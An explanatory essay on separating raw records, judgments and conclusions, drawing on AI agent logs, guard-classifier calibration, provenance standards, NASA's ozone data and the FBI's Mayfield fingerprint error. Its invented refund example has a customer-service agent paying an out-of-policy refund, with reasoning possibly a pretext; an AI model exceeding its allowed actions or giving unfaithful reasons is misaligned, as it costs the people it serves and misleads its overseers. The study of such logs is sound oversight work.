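# Keeping raw observation separate from interpretation in records of AI model behaviour

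## What a record of model behaviour contains

A record of model behaviour stores information about what an AI model did on a particular occasion. It can include the model's input and output text, the actions the model took through other software, and any labels or notes that people and programs added afterwards. Companies that deploy models keep these records to catch faults and abuse. Outside evaluators use them to check whether a test measured what its designers wanted, and regulators may ask for them after something has gone wrong.

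Records have grown longer as models have begun to work as *agents*, which call tools such as databases, web browsers or payment systems in a loop until they finish a task. The final result of such a run leaves out most of what matters. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two coding agents that get the same mark on a pass/fail score, although one failed through a small syntax error and the other by deleting an entire branch of the codebase.

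Records of model behaviour contain three kinds of material. The *raw record* is what the system captured while the model ran: inputs, outputs, tool calls and their results, any logged reasoning, times and version numbers. A *transcript* is the raw record of one conversation or agent run, in order. A *judgment* is a label or score that a classifier, an AI judge or a human labeller gives to a raw record. A *conclusion* is an analyst's statement about cause, intent, severity or frequency, based on raw records and judgments.

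*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide led by the UK AI Security Institute, uses "log" for any record that comes from using an AI system, which can include scores from earlier analyses. That is sensible for the guide's purpose, since scores help researchers choose which transcripts to read, but it means a file called a log may already contain someone's judgement.

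### A refund in three layers

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent. Its instructions allow refunds within 30 days of delivery, and later refunds for faulty goods if the customer sends a photograph. The shop and its numbers are invented, but Kirgis and colleagues list agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.

On 12 April a customer writes that her kettle leaks and that she wants her money back. She sends no photograph at any point in the conversation. The agent queries the order database, which returns a price of $64 and a delivery date of 2 March, 41 days earlier. The model then writes in its reasoning that the kettle is faulty, so the 30-day limit does not apply. It calls the payment tool, receives a confirmation, and tells the customer that the money is on its way.

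All of that is raw record. The software that runs the model and passes along its tool calls logged each event as it happened. A reader can establish from the log that the agent requested a $64 refund, that both refund rules were in its input, and that it went ahead without a photograph. Whether the kettle leaked remains unknown, as does whether the money arrived, because the log holds only the payment tool's confirmation.

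The reasoning in the transcript needs more care than the rest. Many models write such text, known as *chain of thought*, before they answer or act, and a log can capture it exactly. But *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers trace what agents do, points out that a reasoning trace is text the model emitted, not an observation of the computation that produced the answer. A model may cite a passage it did not use, or act on a stored memory it never mentions. So the transcript is good evidence that the agent *wrote* that the limit did not apply, but much weaker evidence that it paid for that reason.

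That night the shop's monitoring pipeline runs a *classifier*, a program that sorts inputs into categories, over the day's transcripts. The kettle conversation gets a score of 0.91 for "policy violation", which is the judgment. A working system usually acts on such a score without anyone reading the text. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, which documents the company's content classifier, suggests filtering the content, sending it for review, or taking action against the account. In the shop, any conversation that scores above 0.8 goes into a queue.

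An analyst reviewing the queue then writes that the agent "deliberately ignored the refund policy". This is the conclusion, and it goes well beyond the other two layers. The score recorded only a violation, not intent. "Ignored" also fits the transcript poorly, since the agent mentioned the 30-day limit and applied half of the exception to it. Perhaps the model lost track of the photograph clause. Perhaps it would have refunded anyone who complained, and the reasoning was a pretext. The analyst could try to find out by rerunning the conversation with the clause in a different place, or with a customer who gives no reason, and seeing whether the refund still goes through. Wang and colleagues argue more generally that a claim about what caused an outcome is a claim about what would have happened otherwise, and reading a log cannot settle that.

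The policy may also be at fault. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed τ-Bench Airline, a test in which agents act as airline customer-service staff, and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. In nine of them, the policy was inconsistent with the answer key, so an agent could follow its instructions and fail. When the researchers excluded the 25 tasks, the average share of tasks that agents got right five times out of five rose from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent. An analyst who had only the failing grades could not have seen these problems.

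### What a score of 0.91 measures

Many of the classifiers that monitor deployed models are themselves language models, called guard models, trained to answer "safe" or "unsafe". Somebody has to turn that answer into a number. *TWGuard* (2026) describes one way, which is to raise *e* to the power of the log-probability that the model assigned to the first token (a word or piece of a word) of its answer. If the guard answered "unsafe" with a log-probability of −0.094, the score is e^−0.094, or about 0.91.

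The number therefore measures how strongly one version of one model leaned towards one word, given one prompt. To read it as "91 per cent likely to be a violation", the shop needs evidence that the guard has good *calibration*, meaning that of all the transcripts scoring around 0.91, about 91 per cent really are violations. The usual measure of the shortfall is expected calibration error. It sorts N predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the share of correct predictions and the average confidence, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin b by the number n_b of predictions in it:

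ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Guards differ a great deal in how well their scores are calibrated. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested nine guards on 12 benchmarks and found a tendency towards overconfidence, with significant miscalibration under jailbreak attacks (inputs written to get round a model's safeguards). *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) measured a calibration error of only 4.3 per cent for a guard that outputs just a label, and a one-parameter correction reduced it to 1.5 per cent. In the same study, 99.8 per cent of the scores from a guard that reasons before giving its verdict were at zero or one. A score of 0.91 is therefore ordinary and fairly trustworthy from the label-only guard, but would be very unusual from the reasoning guard.

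Even an accurate classifier can be confidently wrong. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) counts the errors that guards make with more than 90 per cent confidence, a range that includes the kettle's score. Qwen3Guard, among the strongest classifiers in that comparison, had a substantially higher rate of such errors than the study's own model. How much this matters depends on what the shop does with the score. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for content moderators, tests whether confidence can be used to decide when a classifier should abstain and pass the item to a human reviewer. That use only requires the scores to put the doubtful cases in roughly the right order, whereas estimating how many violations took place requires them to be accurate probabilities.

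The shop could have used an *AI judge* instead, which is a language model prompted to label or score another model's transcript, usually with a written rubric. A judge can apply a category that nobody has trained a classifier for, but the rubric then becomes part of what the label means. Dubois and colleagues, for example, wanted to find runs in which agents refused cybersecurity tasks. A keyword search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" caught a few and missed others, so they wrote a rubric with four grades of refusal for a language model to apply. Its accuracy across all four labels was 99.0 per cent on a 400-sample check. While reviewing the results, they noticed agents that gave up and called the task unsolvable, and they widened "indirect refusal" to include them. This changed the label's meaning without changing the transcripts, so an archive that stored "indirect refusal" without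 the version of the rubric would mix two definitions under one name.

Judges sometimes make the more basic mistake of reporting content that is plainly absent from the transcript, according to Dubois and colleagues, who advise making the judge cite the relevant lines. These citations help a later reader only if that reader still has the lines.

### How the layers get mixed

This can happen without anyone being careless or dishonest. A reasonable engineer at the shop might make any of the following decisions on a busy afternoon.

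**The label replaces the text.** To save space, the shop deletes transcripts after a month and keeps only a row with the date, the order number and "policy violation, 0.91". In August an engineer discovers that the classifier's prompt included the 30-day rule but left out the exception for faulty goods. She knows that some of the old labels are wrong, but she can't find out which because the shop has deleted the transcripts she would need for *rescoring* (applying the corrected classifier to the stored raw records).

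**A summary goes into the field for the output.** Long conversations are tedious to read, so a language model condenses them, and a developer saves the result in the database column named "output". The kettle entry now reads, "Agent refunded an out-of-policy order after customer complained." This omits the leak and the agent's stated reason. It also puts a judgment, "out-of-policy", where readers expect the agent's own words. The error is easier to miss than a deleted transcript, which would leave an obvious gap.

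**A later report repeats the label as a fact.** The quarterly report for the shop's board contains the sentence "the agent broke the refund policy 5,850 times", but the shop knows only that the classifier flagged 5,850 conversations. If the agent held 100,000 conversations that quarter and broke the policy in 1,000 of them, a classifier with a *sensitivity* of 90 per cent (the share of true violations it flags) and a *specificity* of 95 per cent (the share of innocent conversations it leaves alone) would flag 900 true violations and 4,950 of the other 99,000 conversations. About 85 per cent of the reported violations would then be false alarms, even though both rates sound high. The report can also repeat the analyst's note, presenting "deliberately ignored" as a finding about the agent's character.

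### Tracing where a statement came from

*Provenance* is the recorded history of a piece of data: what it was made from, by what process, by whom and when. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a general vocabulary for describing provenance, called PROV. The *PROV Model Primer* (2013) introduces it with the example of a blogger who suspects an error in a newspaper's crime chart. She traces the data from the article to the chart, then to a table of regional totals, and finally to a government dataset, and she learns who compiled the chart.

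The vocabulary has three main types, which W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines. An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, whether physical, digital or conceptual. An *activity* is a process that takes some time and uses, changes or produces entities. An *agent* bears some form of responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity, and can be a person, an organisation or running software. (The AI agent in the shop is an agent in this sense too, and so are the classifier and the analyst.)

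In the refund example the transcript, the score and the note are entities. The scoring run and the analyst's review are activities. In PROV's own notation, part of the history looks like this:

```
used(scoring, transcript)
wasGeneratedBy(score, scoring)
wasAssociatedWith(scoring, guard_v3)
actedOnBehalfOf(guard_v3, shop)
used(review, score)
wasGeneratedBy(note, review)
wasAssociatedWith(review, analyst)
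```

An auditor might notice that no line connects the review to the transcript. Either nobody recorded that step, or the analyst wrote "deliberately ignored" from the score alone, without opening the transcript. Adding the missing line would not fully settle where the conclusion came from, because an analyst can open a transcript and still base the conclusion on the score. W3C distinguishes using a thing from deriving something from it, and gives the example of a painter who mixes a paint that never reaches the canvas.

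The same vocabulary can describe the steps within the agent's run. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) treats each call to a model as an activity that uses a prompt and a particular model, with its settings, and generates a response. It also links each tool execution to the model calls that informed it. The paper applies this to a metal 3D-printing workflow under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where a model's decision about one layer feeds into its decision about the next, so a single error can spread. In the kettle example, someone could trace the payment back to the exact prompt that contained the photograph clause.

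PROV can express that the note came from the score, but not whether the score supports the note. Wang and colleagues add relations for support and contradiction, and they also label each link by its origin. A link is *instrumented* if the running system emitted it, *inferred* if a person or a model assigned it afterwards, and *declared* if the agent reported it about itself. The payment call is instrumented, the link from transcript to "policy violation" is inferred, and the agent's stated reason for paying is declared. Wang and colleagues regard declared links as the weakest and warn against reporting a single accuracy figure for links of different types.

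### What a hash proves

Provenance is of little use if someone can later edit the transcript undetected. The common safeguard is a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file into a short string called a digest. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015), the US government's specification, includes SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 characters. Changing the refund in the transcript from $64 to $46 will, with very high probability, change the digest. It is also computationally infeasible to construct two different files with the same digest, or a file that matches a given digest.

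The shop can compute a digest of the transcript when the conversation ends, and anyone who later receives the transcript can compute it again. If the two digests match, the file is identical to the one the shop hashed. The log may still have been incomplete from the start, or the output column may have held a summary instead of the real output. A mismatch is also ambiguous, because a harmless export that rearranges the fields will cause one.

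If the shop keeps both the file and the digest, an employee who alters the file can recompute the digest. The digest protects outsiders only when it is out of the shop's reach, for instance with an auditor. Even then, the auditor needs a *chain of custody*, the documented sequence of who held the evidence and what they did to it. Wang and colleagues found that the descriptions of the agent-tracing systems they reviewed did not report signing or other protection against tampering, so readers can trust a trace only about as much as they trust the party holding it.

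### Whether to keep the layers apart

One answer is to keep every layer separately. The shop would store the transcript and never alter it. Each judgment would go in a separate entry with the classifier's version and a link to the transcript, and each conclusion would cite the judgments and passages behind it. Kirgis and colleagues ask for part of this when they recommend that a test's log include the grader's input, rubric and decision alongside the agent's submission. People could then correct a mistake in one layer without changing the others. For example, the shop could withdraw "deliberately ignored" and keep the 0.91, or replace the 0.91 and keep the transcript.

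Others would keep only the judgments. The kettle transcript contains a customer's name, address and complaint, and the shop may have a hundred thousand like it. A row with a date and a score takes up almost no space and reveals very little if stolen. Privacy law can also favour keeping less. Kirgis and colleagues expect developers to resist sharing logs on grounds of privacy and trade secrets, and they suggest anonymising transcripts and restricting who can see them. They also address the objection that having the best models read very long transcripts several times costs too much, replying that log analysis is still cheaper at the margin than alternatives such as running more tests. If the shop only ever wants a weekly count, discarding the text may be reasonable, but nobody can then check the classifier's judgments against the conversations. Keeping a digest of the deleted transcript doesn't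 help much, because it could authenticate an exact copy if one turned up but couldn't restore the text.

A more philosophical objection is that nobody can make the separation, because no observation is free of interpretation. An engineer chose which events to log and whether to include the reasoning. The delivery date in the order database may show only that a courier ticked a box. The classifier's 0.91 is a judgment to someone investigating the agent, but a raw record to someone investigating the classifier. The PROV documents support much of this. W3C notes that what counts as a primary source "can be up to interpretation", and that the same entity can be a primary source for one thing and not for another. *The PROV Data Model*, a page of documentation for a software library that implements the standard, describes provenance as someone's account of what happened, so two conflicting accounts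 of the same refund could both be valid PROV. The objection leaves open whether a less interpreted layer can still overturn a more interpreted one, as stored satellite readings of ozone once did.

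## Satellite ozone readings flagged as errors and later recovered

NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite, launched in October 1978, carried the Total Ozone Mapping Spectrometer (TOMS). TOMS measured ultraviolet sunlight scattered back from the Earth, and NASA used those measurements to calculate how much ozone was in the column of air below. Scientists express this amount in Dobson units (DU), where one unit is enough ozone to form a layer 0.01 mm thick at standard temperature and pressure. The 300 DU that was considered normal at the South Pole would therefore form a layer 3 mm thick.

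In October 1983, satellite ozone readings over part of Antarctica fell below 180 Dobson units (DU), and NASA's software flagged them as possible errors. The ozone hole was first made public by Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey, who reported in *Nature* in May 1985 that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had dropped steeply. They had used a Dobson spectrophotometer, which measures ozone from the ground. Antarctic measurements with this type of instrument date back to 1957, according to NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere. Halley's October values first fell below 200 DU in 1983, according to Gavin Schmidt's 2017 reconstruction on RealClimate, a climate-science blog.

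NASA confirmed the British finding from readings it already held. Its scientists showed a satellite map of the hole at a conference in Prague in August 1985. A year later Richard Stolarski and colleagues published data showing a 40 per cent fall in the October ozone minimum between 1979 and 1985.

### The story that the computer threw the data away

Many people know this episode as a story about bad software. In *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, Pukelsheim (1990) repeated what he had heard, which was that NASA would have found the hole first if its programs had not used robust statistics (methods that limit the influence of extreme values), which suppressed the low readings. In this version, NASA went back and looked only after others had published. OzDASL's *Finding the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, a page in a library of statistics teaching material, notes that the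 story often serves as a warning about how to treat outliers.

Pukelsheim, a statistician, asked colleagues for details, but nobody had any. In April 1990 he received a letter from Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's ozone processing team, who blamed the story on a colleague's mistaken answer in a television interview. McPeters wrote that the software flagged suspect values rather than simply throwing them out. TOMS made about 50 million measurements a year, and encoding or transmission errors spoiled a small fraction of them. To catch these errors, the software flagged any value under 180 DU, since nobody had reliably reported ozone that low before 1983. People noticed a jump in the number of these flags when the team processed the October 1983 data the following July.

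They suspected the instrument, so they compared its readings with the only Antarctic ground data they had, from the South Pole station, which was reporting 300 DU. The station's observers had measured at the wrong wavelengths, but nobody knew this yet, so the satellite readings appeared to be wrong.

*The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) describes the delays before and after this check. Slow computers and a lack of digital data links had left the processing nearly nine months behind. When Shanklin wrote to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm values of around 200 DU at Halley, nobody there had the results. His letter also went to a centre that wasn't running the satellite instruments. In October 1984, the South Pole station sent new readings directly to the team, which agreed with the satellite data. The team submitted an abstract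 on the low values to the Prague conference that December, five months before the British paper came out.

Both accounts come from people who look bad in the popular story, and they differ on whether the processing took place in June or July. But Farman, who thought NASA had handled the matter badly, agrees with them on the main point. In a British Library interview that a reader quoted on RealClimate, he said that NASA knew about the low values in about January 1985, before his own paper appeared, and that NASA "didn't delete it".

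He complained that the software had flagged about 70 per cent of the October data and nobody had been looking. He thought someone had forgotten to make it report how much it was disregarding. The file format did provide for such a report. The *User's Guide* to the first year of TOMS data (Fleig, Klenk and colleagues, 1982) describes a summary at the end of each orbit's file, with a count of the samples that had failed each test. McPeters's account of a sudden rise in flags fits well with such a summary.

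The same guide does support a small part of the popular story. If the calculated ozone at high latitudes fell outside 180 to 650 DU, the software assigned quality flag 9 and replaced the ozone value with −999. Someone reading the file could tell that a value was out of range, but not whether it was 175 or 120. The guide covers the first year of data, and NASA had changed the tape format by the time it archived the fourth, so NASA may have handled the October 1983 values differently. Still, "never just thrown out" is truer of the measurements of light than of the ozone figures that NASA calculated from them.

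The evidence favours the participants' account. NASA kept the measurements and noticed the anomaly before the British paper appeared, but a backlog and then a bad check delayed its work. Even a prompt look at the data might not have revealed the hole. Bhartia and McPeters point out that satellites had recorded values of 200 DU over Antarctica as far back as 1970, so such readings were not surprising on their own. The British team spotted the unexpected year-to-year decline in its long series from one station.

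### From measured light to a map

The *Nimbus–7 Total Ozone Mapping Spectrometer (TOMS) Data Products User's Guide* (McPeters, Bhartia and colleagues, 1996) sorts the data into levels, with higher numbers for more processing. Level 1 contains the instrument's uncalibrated measurements of light, with times, locations and calibration information. Level 2 contains an ozone value for each scene the instrument viewed. Level 3 contains the daily averages from which people draw maps, on a grid of cells measuring 1 degree of latitude by 1.25 degrees of longitude.

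The step from Level 1 to Level 2 takes some physics. Ozone absorbs certain ultraviolet wavelengths strongly and others hardly at all. For each wavelength the software divides the light coming back from the Earth, *I*, by the incoming sunlight, *F*, and converts the ratio into an "N-value":

N = −100 log₁₀(I / F)

Light dims roughly exponentially as it passes through an absorber, so taking the logarithm gives a number, the N-value, that rises roughly in proportion to the ozone. The software then subtracts the N-value at a weakly absorbed wavelength from the one at a strongly absorbed wavelength, which cancels errors that affect both equally. Fleig and colleagues give 312.5 and 331.2 nanometres as one such pair. The software then finds the amount of ozone by looking up the difference in a table of expected values, given the latitude, the angle of the sun and the brightness of the surface.

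Suppose, with invented numbers, that the table lists a difference of 70 for 200 DU and 80 for 250 DU. A measured difference of 76 is six-tenths of the way between them, which gives 230 DU. A measured difference of 62 is below the lowest value in the table. Continuing the line would give 160 DU, but nobody had worked out how light would behave in air with so little ozone. NASA had calculated its tables from 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height, none of which contained less than 200 DU in total. The software accepted results down to 180 DU and flagged anything lower. The flag therefore showed that a reading was outside the range the method could handle, even though the instrument might have been working perfectly.

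To recover the readings, the team needed profiles for thinner ozone. Bhartia and McPeters explain that the team made temporary ones by extending the trend between the 200 and 250 DU profiles. For example, if a layer held 38 DU in the 250 DU profile and 30 in the 200 DU profile, it would hold 22 in a new profile for 150 DU. Balloon soundings later showed that the new profiles had the wrong shape in the lower stratosphere. The resulting map of 1 October 1983 was somewhat inaccurate, but its basic pattern resembles that of a recent map for the same day.

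Level 1 made the recovery possible because it held the ozone program's input measurements. Level 3 would not have helped, because it leaves out flagged values. If a cell contained readings of 170, 175 and 190 DU and the software flagged the first two, the average would come out as 190. An outsider with the Level 2 tape might have got a rough ozone figure from the N-values. In the 1982 format, the record that held −999 also had space for them, but only as whole numbers, and one unit of N corresponds to a difference of about 2.3 per cent in the light. NASA's *TOMS Nimbus-7 Ozone (O3) Total Column 1-Orbit L2 Swath*, the catalogue entry for a later version of these data, still lists N-values.

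This team routinely ran old measurements through new software. Kleespies (2015), in *Discovering the ozone hole*, recalls reprocessing readings from 1970–71 when he joined it in the late 1970s. By 1996 NASA had reprocessed the TOMS record three times. Before the third round, TOMS ozone values had differed by about 3 per cent from those of another instrument on the same satellite. McPeters and colleagues traced most of the difference to the wavelength calibration done before launch. Someone had mismeasured the edges of three spectral lines, and a separate correction had been applied with the wrong sign. The original film strips no longer existed, but a tracing did, with the measured positions written on it. NASA had been slightly wrong for nearly two decades about which wavelengths it had measured, and it could correct the error without new satellite observations.

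### Flagging a reading instead of deleting it

It follows that when a reading looks wrong, data managers should mark it and say why, but leave it in place. Many of them would accept this rule. People who want clean averages can exclude the marked reading, and anyone who later doubts the test it failed can still examine it. By 1996 NASA's Level 2 files followed the rule more closely than the 1982 format had. They kept the flagged ozone values as well as the flags, and let users decide whether to accept the lower-quality values.

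Scientists already had a reason to be cautious about deleting unexpected ozone readings from the Antarctic. In a 1968 paper that the British Antarctic Survey quotes, Gordon Dobson recalled that the Halley Bay values for September and October 1956 were about 150 units lower than expected, based on readings from Spitsbergen in the Arctic shifted by six months. The low values turned out to be part of a natural annual cycle peculiar to the Antarctic. A filter that deleted values far from the Arctic pattern would have removed the evidence for this cycle, along with the baseline that the British team later needed.

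Flags are useful only if somebody reads them. If 70 per cent of a region's readings fail the same test in one month, that pattern is far more informative than any single flag, but someone has to count the flags to see it. Counting them can reveal a problem even where the software has overwritten the values, but not how low the ozone went.

### Whether any of these data were raw

Philosophers have long objected that there is no such thing as a raw observation. Norwood Russell Hanson argued in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958) that what people see depends on what they already believe. He imagined Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watching the same dawn, with Tycho seeing the sun rise and Kepler seeing the Earth turn to bring it into view. *"Raw Data" Is an Oxymoron* (2013), a collection edited by the historian Lisa Gitelman, examines how people in different fields produce the data they later treat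 as given.

TOMS illustrates the objection well. Nobody has ever observed 170 DU directly, because it is calculated using a ratio, a logarithm and a table. The lower-level data also depend on human choices. Engineers chose six wavelengths and ignored the rest, and a detector reading means nothing without a calibration, which in this case was wrong. NASA named its Level 1 product the "Raw Unit Tape", but the tapes also contained terrain pressure and snow thickness from other sources. NASA's catalogue has an entry, *BUV/Nimbus-4 Level 1 Radiance and Housekeeping Data in Telemetry Units V001*, for the still rawer instrument counts from which NASA made the raw-unit product for the earlier Nimbus 4 satellite.

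Even so, "raw" can be understood as a relation between two steps. An ozone value is a result for the person who calculates it and raw material for the person who averages it into a map. W3C's PROV standard similarly lets one item be a primary source for some questions and not for others. Level 1 data were useful in 1984 because they did not depend on the assumption in doubt. These measurements of light relied on theory about optics and electronics, but none of that theory required Antarctic ozone to stay above 200 DU. That limit was built into the ozone tables, so NASA could drop it and recalculate the ozone values from the Level 1 data.

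James Bogen and James Woodward's "Saving the Phenomena" (1988) distinguishes data from phenomena. *Data* are the records that a particular instrument produces, with all its quirks. *Phenomena* are the stable features of the world that people infer from data and that scientific theories explain. The paper's example is the melting point of lead. Individual thermometer readings scatter, and no theory of lead predicts each one, but together they are evidence for a melting point of about 327°C. The ozone hole is also a phenomenon. The Halley instrument measured ozone from the ground and TOMS measured it from orbit, so they were prone to different faults, and their agreement is hard to explain unless the ozone had really been lost.

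It is hard to decide what to keep in an archive because the people setting it up don't know which assumption will fail. The stored light measurements were enough for NASA to fix the ozone tables, but fixing the wavelengths also required a tracing of a film strip from before launch, which few people would have thought to list as data.

An archive also cannot repair a measurement that was wrong from the start. The South Pole readings from late 1983 were a raw record too, but the station's scientists later classed them as "erroneous and uncorrectable" in a paper that McPeters quoted to Pukelsheim. In the summer of 1984, NASA had two stored sets of readings, one at 300 DU and one below 180 DU, and the wrong set came from the more trusted source. The next spring's measurements settled the matter.

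## A fingerprint whose recorded features changed to fit a suspect

The ozone team could redo its calculation because nobody had adjusted the light measurements to agree with the result. In March 2004, an FBI fingerprint examiner made such an adjustment, apparently without noticing. He marked the features of a print from a crime scene, compared it with a suspect's print, and then changed his reading of the crime-scene print to fit the suspect's better, although the photograph he was reading had not changed.

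### From a plastic bag in Madrid to a lawyer in Oregon

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. The Spanish National Police recovered two usable fingerprints from a bag of detonators in a stolen van near one of the stations, and sent images of them abroad through Interpol. On 19 March the FBI wrongly identified one of the prints as the left index finger of Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. On 6 May agents arrested him as a material witness (someone a court can detain because it needs their testimony).

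*A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the US Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General, reconstructs the mistake from about 70 interviews and thousands of pages of documents. Fingerprint examiners rely mainly on points where a ridge ends or splits in two. They compare where these points lie and how many ridges run between them. Terry Green, a supervisor in the FBI's fingerprint unit, marked seven such points on the Madrid print so a computer could search for similar prints. He coded four as ridge endings and three as splits.

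The FBI's system held the prints of more than 47 million people. The computer returned 20 candidates from its file of criminal arrests and ranked Mayfield fourth. He was in the file because police had arrested him as a teenager, on a charge that never led to a conviction.

A search like this will probably find the person who left the print if they are in the database. Otherwise, it returns the people whose prints are most similar among millions of strangers, and those are the people an examiner is most likely to confuse with the true source. The man who left the Madrid print was not in the database, and Mayfield's print happened to be extraordinarily similar to his.

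### How the features changed

Green eventually charted 15 points that the two prints seemed to share. The Inspector General could check each one against the finger of the man who had left the Madrid print. Ten were real features of that print, and Mayfield's finger happened to have similar features in similar places. The other five did not exist on the true source's finger. They lay in blurred or ambiguous parts of the image, and Green had marked none of them before he saw Mayfield's print.

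He had also revised five of his original seven features after seeing Mayfield's print. He changed three splits to endings and one ending to a split, and he moved another ending down by one ridge. Each change made his record of the Madrid print match Mayfield's more closely. His first reading had been right for four of the five.

Green told investigators that when he compared two prints, he ignored his earlier coding and looked at the crime-scene print afresh. But by then he was looking at it beside the suspect's print. Under an FBI rule, one difference between two prints ruled out an identification unless the examiner had a valid explanation for it. By his own first reading, Green had five differences to explain. He might have been able to explain them, since endings and splits are hard to tell apart in a smudged print. But no rule required him to record his first reading or explain why he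 departed from it. His coding survived only because the computer search required it.

In this report's terms for AI records, the photograph corresponds to the raw record, the marked points are a judgment, and "this is Mayfield's finger" is the conclusion. Green changed his judgment of the points as he moved toward the conclusion, and the changed judgment then counted as support for it.

The examiners handled other evidence in the same way. The whole upper-left part of the Madrid print differed from Mayfield's, and they attributed this to a second touch, perhaps by someone else. They also relied on tiny details such as pores and dots between ridges. Michael Wieners, the unit chief, found one pair of dots "very persuasive", but the dots appeared in only one of Mayfield's recorded prints and were missing from another taken the same day.

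### The people who checked the result

FBI procedure required a second examiner to verify every identification. John Massey, a retired examiner working on contract, verified this one on 19 March, knowing that Green had already declared a match. Wieners agreed with both without doing a full examination, and later admitted that his respect for their skill had biased him. He had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier since becoming chief in 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications.

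On 13 April the Spanish police reported that Mayfield's prints did not match. Two days later the FBI laboratory repeated that it was "absolutely confident", before finding out why the Spanish disagreed. By then the examiners had learned that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist. They had not known this when they made the identification, but the Inspector General thought it probably contributed to their failure to reconsider.

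On 19 May the Spanish police told the FBI that the print came from the right middle finger of Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. The same day Kenneth Moses, an independent expert appointed by the court, testified that the print was Mayfield's. The judge let Mayfield go home the next day, and the FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May.

An international panel of fingerprint experts, which the FBI convened that June, partly blamed the verifiers' knowledge of the first result. The Inspector General found too little evidence for this. Massey declined to be interviewed and had left no notes of his reasoning, and Moses had reached the same answer although he had no FBI colleague to please.

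Moses's agreement is good evidence against pressure from colleagues as an explanation, but much weaker evidence against *anchoring*, the influence of a first answer on later judgments, because Moses also knew the first answer. He later described the moment when his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". But the Spanish examiners also knew the FBI's conclusion, and they rejected it. The fingerprints did resemble each other, and the resemblance might have fooled some examiners who didn't know what the FBI had concluded.

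### Recording the first reading

The Inspector General recommended that examiners document the crime-scene print before a full comparison with a suspect's. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, proposed a procedure built on the same idea, called *linear sequential unmasking*. In the Madrid case, the two proposals together would have worked roughly like this:

1. Green studies the crime-scene print alone. He records the type and position of each feature, and how sure he is of it.
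2. He saves this record before opening Mayfield's print.
3. He compares the two prints.
4. If he now sees a new feature, or thinks he misread an old one, he adds an entry marked as later. The first entry stays.
5. When he weighs the match, he gives less weight to features that he found only after seeing Mayfield's print.

Dror and his co-authors restrict later changes without banning them, which is sensible because a clear print can draw an examiner's attention to something real that he overlooked in a smudged one. The record only has to show which features he marked before seeing the clear print and which he added afterwards.

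This may not have saved Mayfield. It would have exposed the five revisions and cast doubt on the five imaginary points, but ten resemblances would have remained. Moses had found eight persuasive, most of them among those ten, and many American laboratories were comfortable with eight. The Inspector General thought only that written notes would probably have prevented the backward reasoning and might have made the examiners notice how many differences they were explaining away.

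The procedure also takes time. Most database searches end without a match, so writing full notes on every print would waste much of an examiner's day. The Inspector General suggested waiting until a candidate looked promising, then setting that person's print aside and finishing the notes. This saves time, but the examiner has already seen the suspect's print. Keeping the original search coding would partly address this problem with almost no extra work. *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (CSAFE, 2025) describes a worksheet for laboratories that want to adopt an expanded version of the method.

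An FBI review team proposed *blind review* for verification, in which the second examiner does not know the first one's answer. One verification in each case would include decoy prints, and up to 10 per cent of these verifications would contain pairs that nobody had matched. The Inspector General liked the idea but objected that verifiers would know which check was blind and could be less careful with the others. The Inspector General preferred to spread a few non-matching pairs across all verifications, and also warned that the extra documentation would require more staff or fewer cases.

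### Examiners who met their own old cases

The Mayfield case cannot show how often context changes an expert's reading, because it is a single case that investigators chose for its bad outcome. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, tested the effect of context directly. They gave fingerprint experts pairs of prints that the same experts had declared to be matches in real casework, and falsely told them that these were the prints from the FBI's Madrid mistake. This implied that the prints did not match.

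The five participants did not know that they were in a study or that they had seen the prints before. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*, about five years had passed since their original decisions. David Charlton, who ran a British police fingerprint laboratory, had been so certain they would stand by their earlier answers that he urged Itiel Dror not to waste his time.

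Only one of the five still called the prints a match. Three said they did not match, and one could not decide, according to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine. The participants could use their usual laboratory equipment.

Five people are very few, and examiners sometimes change their minds without any prompting. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) cite research in which the same examiners reached different conclusions about the same prints. But chance alone is a poor explanation for this result. Suppose that each expert had a one-in-five probability of abandoning an old decision for no reason. If they did so independently, the probability that at least four of the five would is

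5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.007

or less than 1 per cent. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that context can change an expert's answer, and poor evidence of how often it does. The story was also unusually strong, and it pushed the experts away from a match, whereas Massey's knowledge would have pushed him towards one. Later research tested misleading context during verification itself. It affected specialists as well as lay people, though the lay people more.

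### What chain of custody protects

Courts and investigators have a well-developed way of protecting evidence, called chain of custody. *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (Kent, Chevalier and colleagues, 2006) is NIST guidance on computer forensics for IT staff rather than the police. The international standard ISO/IEC 27037 covers the collection and preservation of digital evidence.

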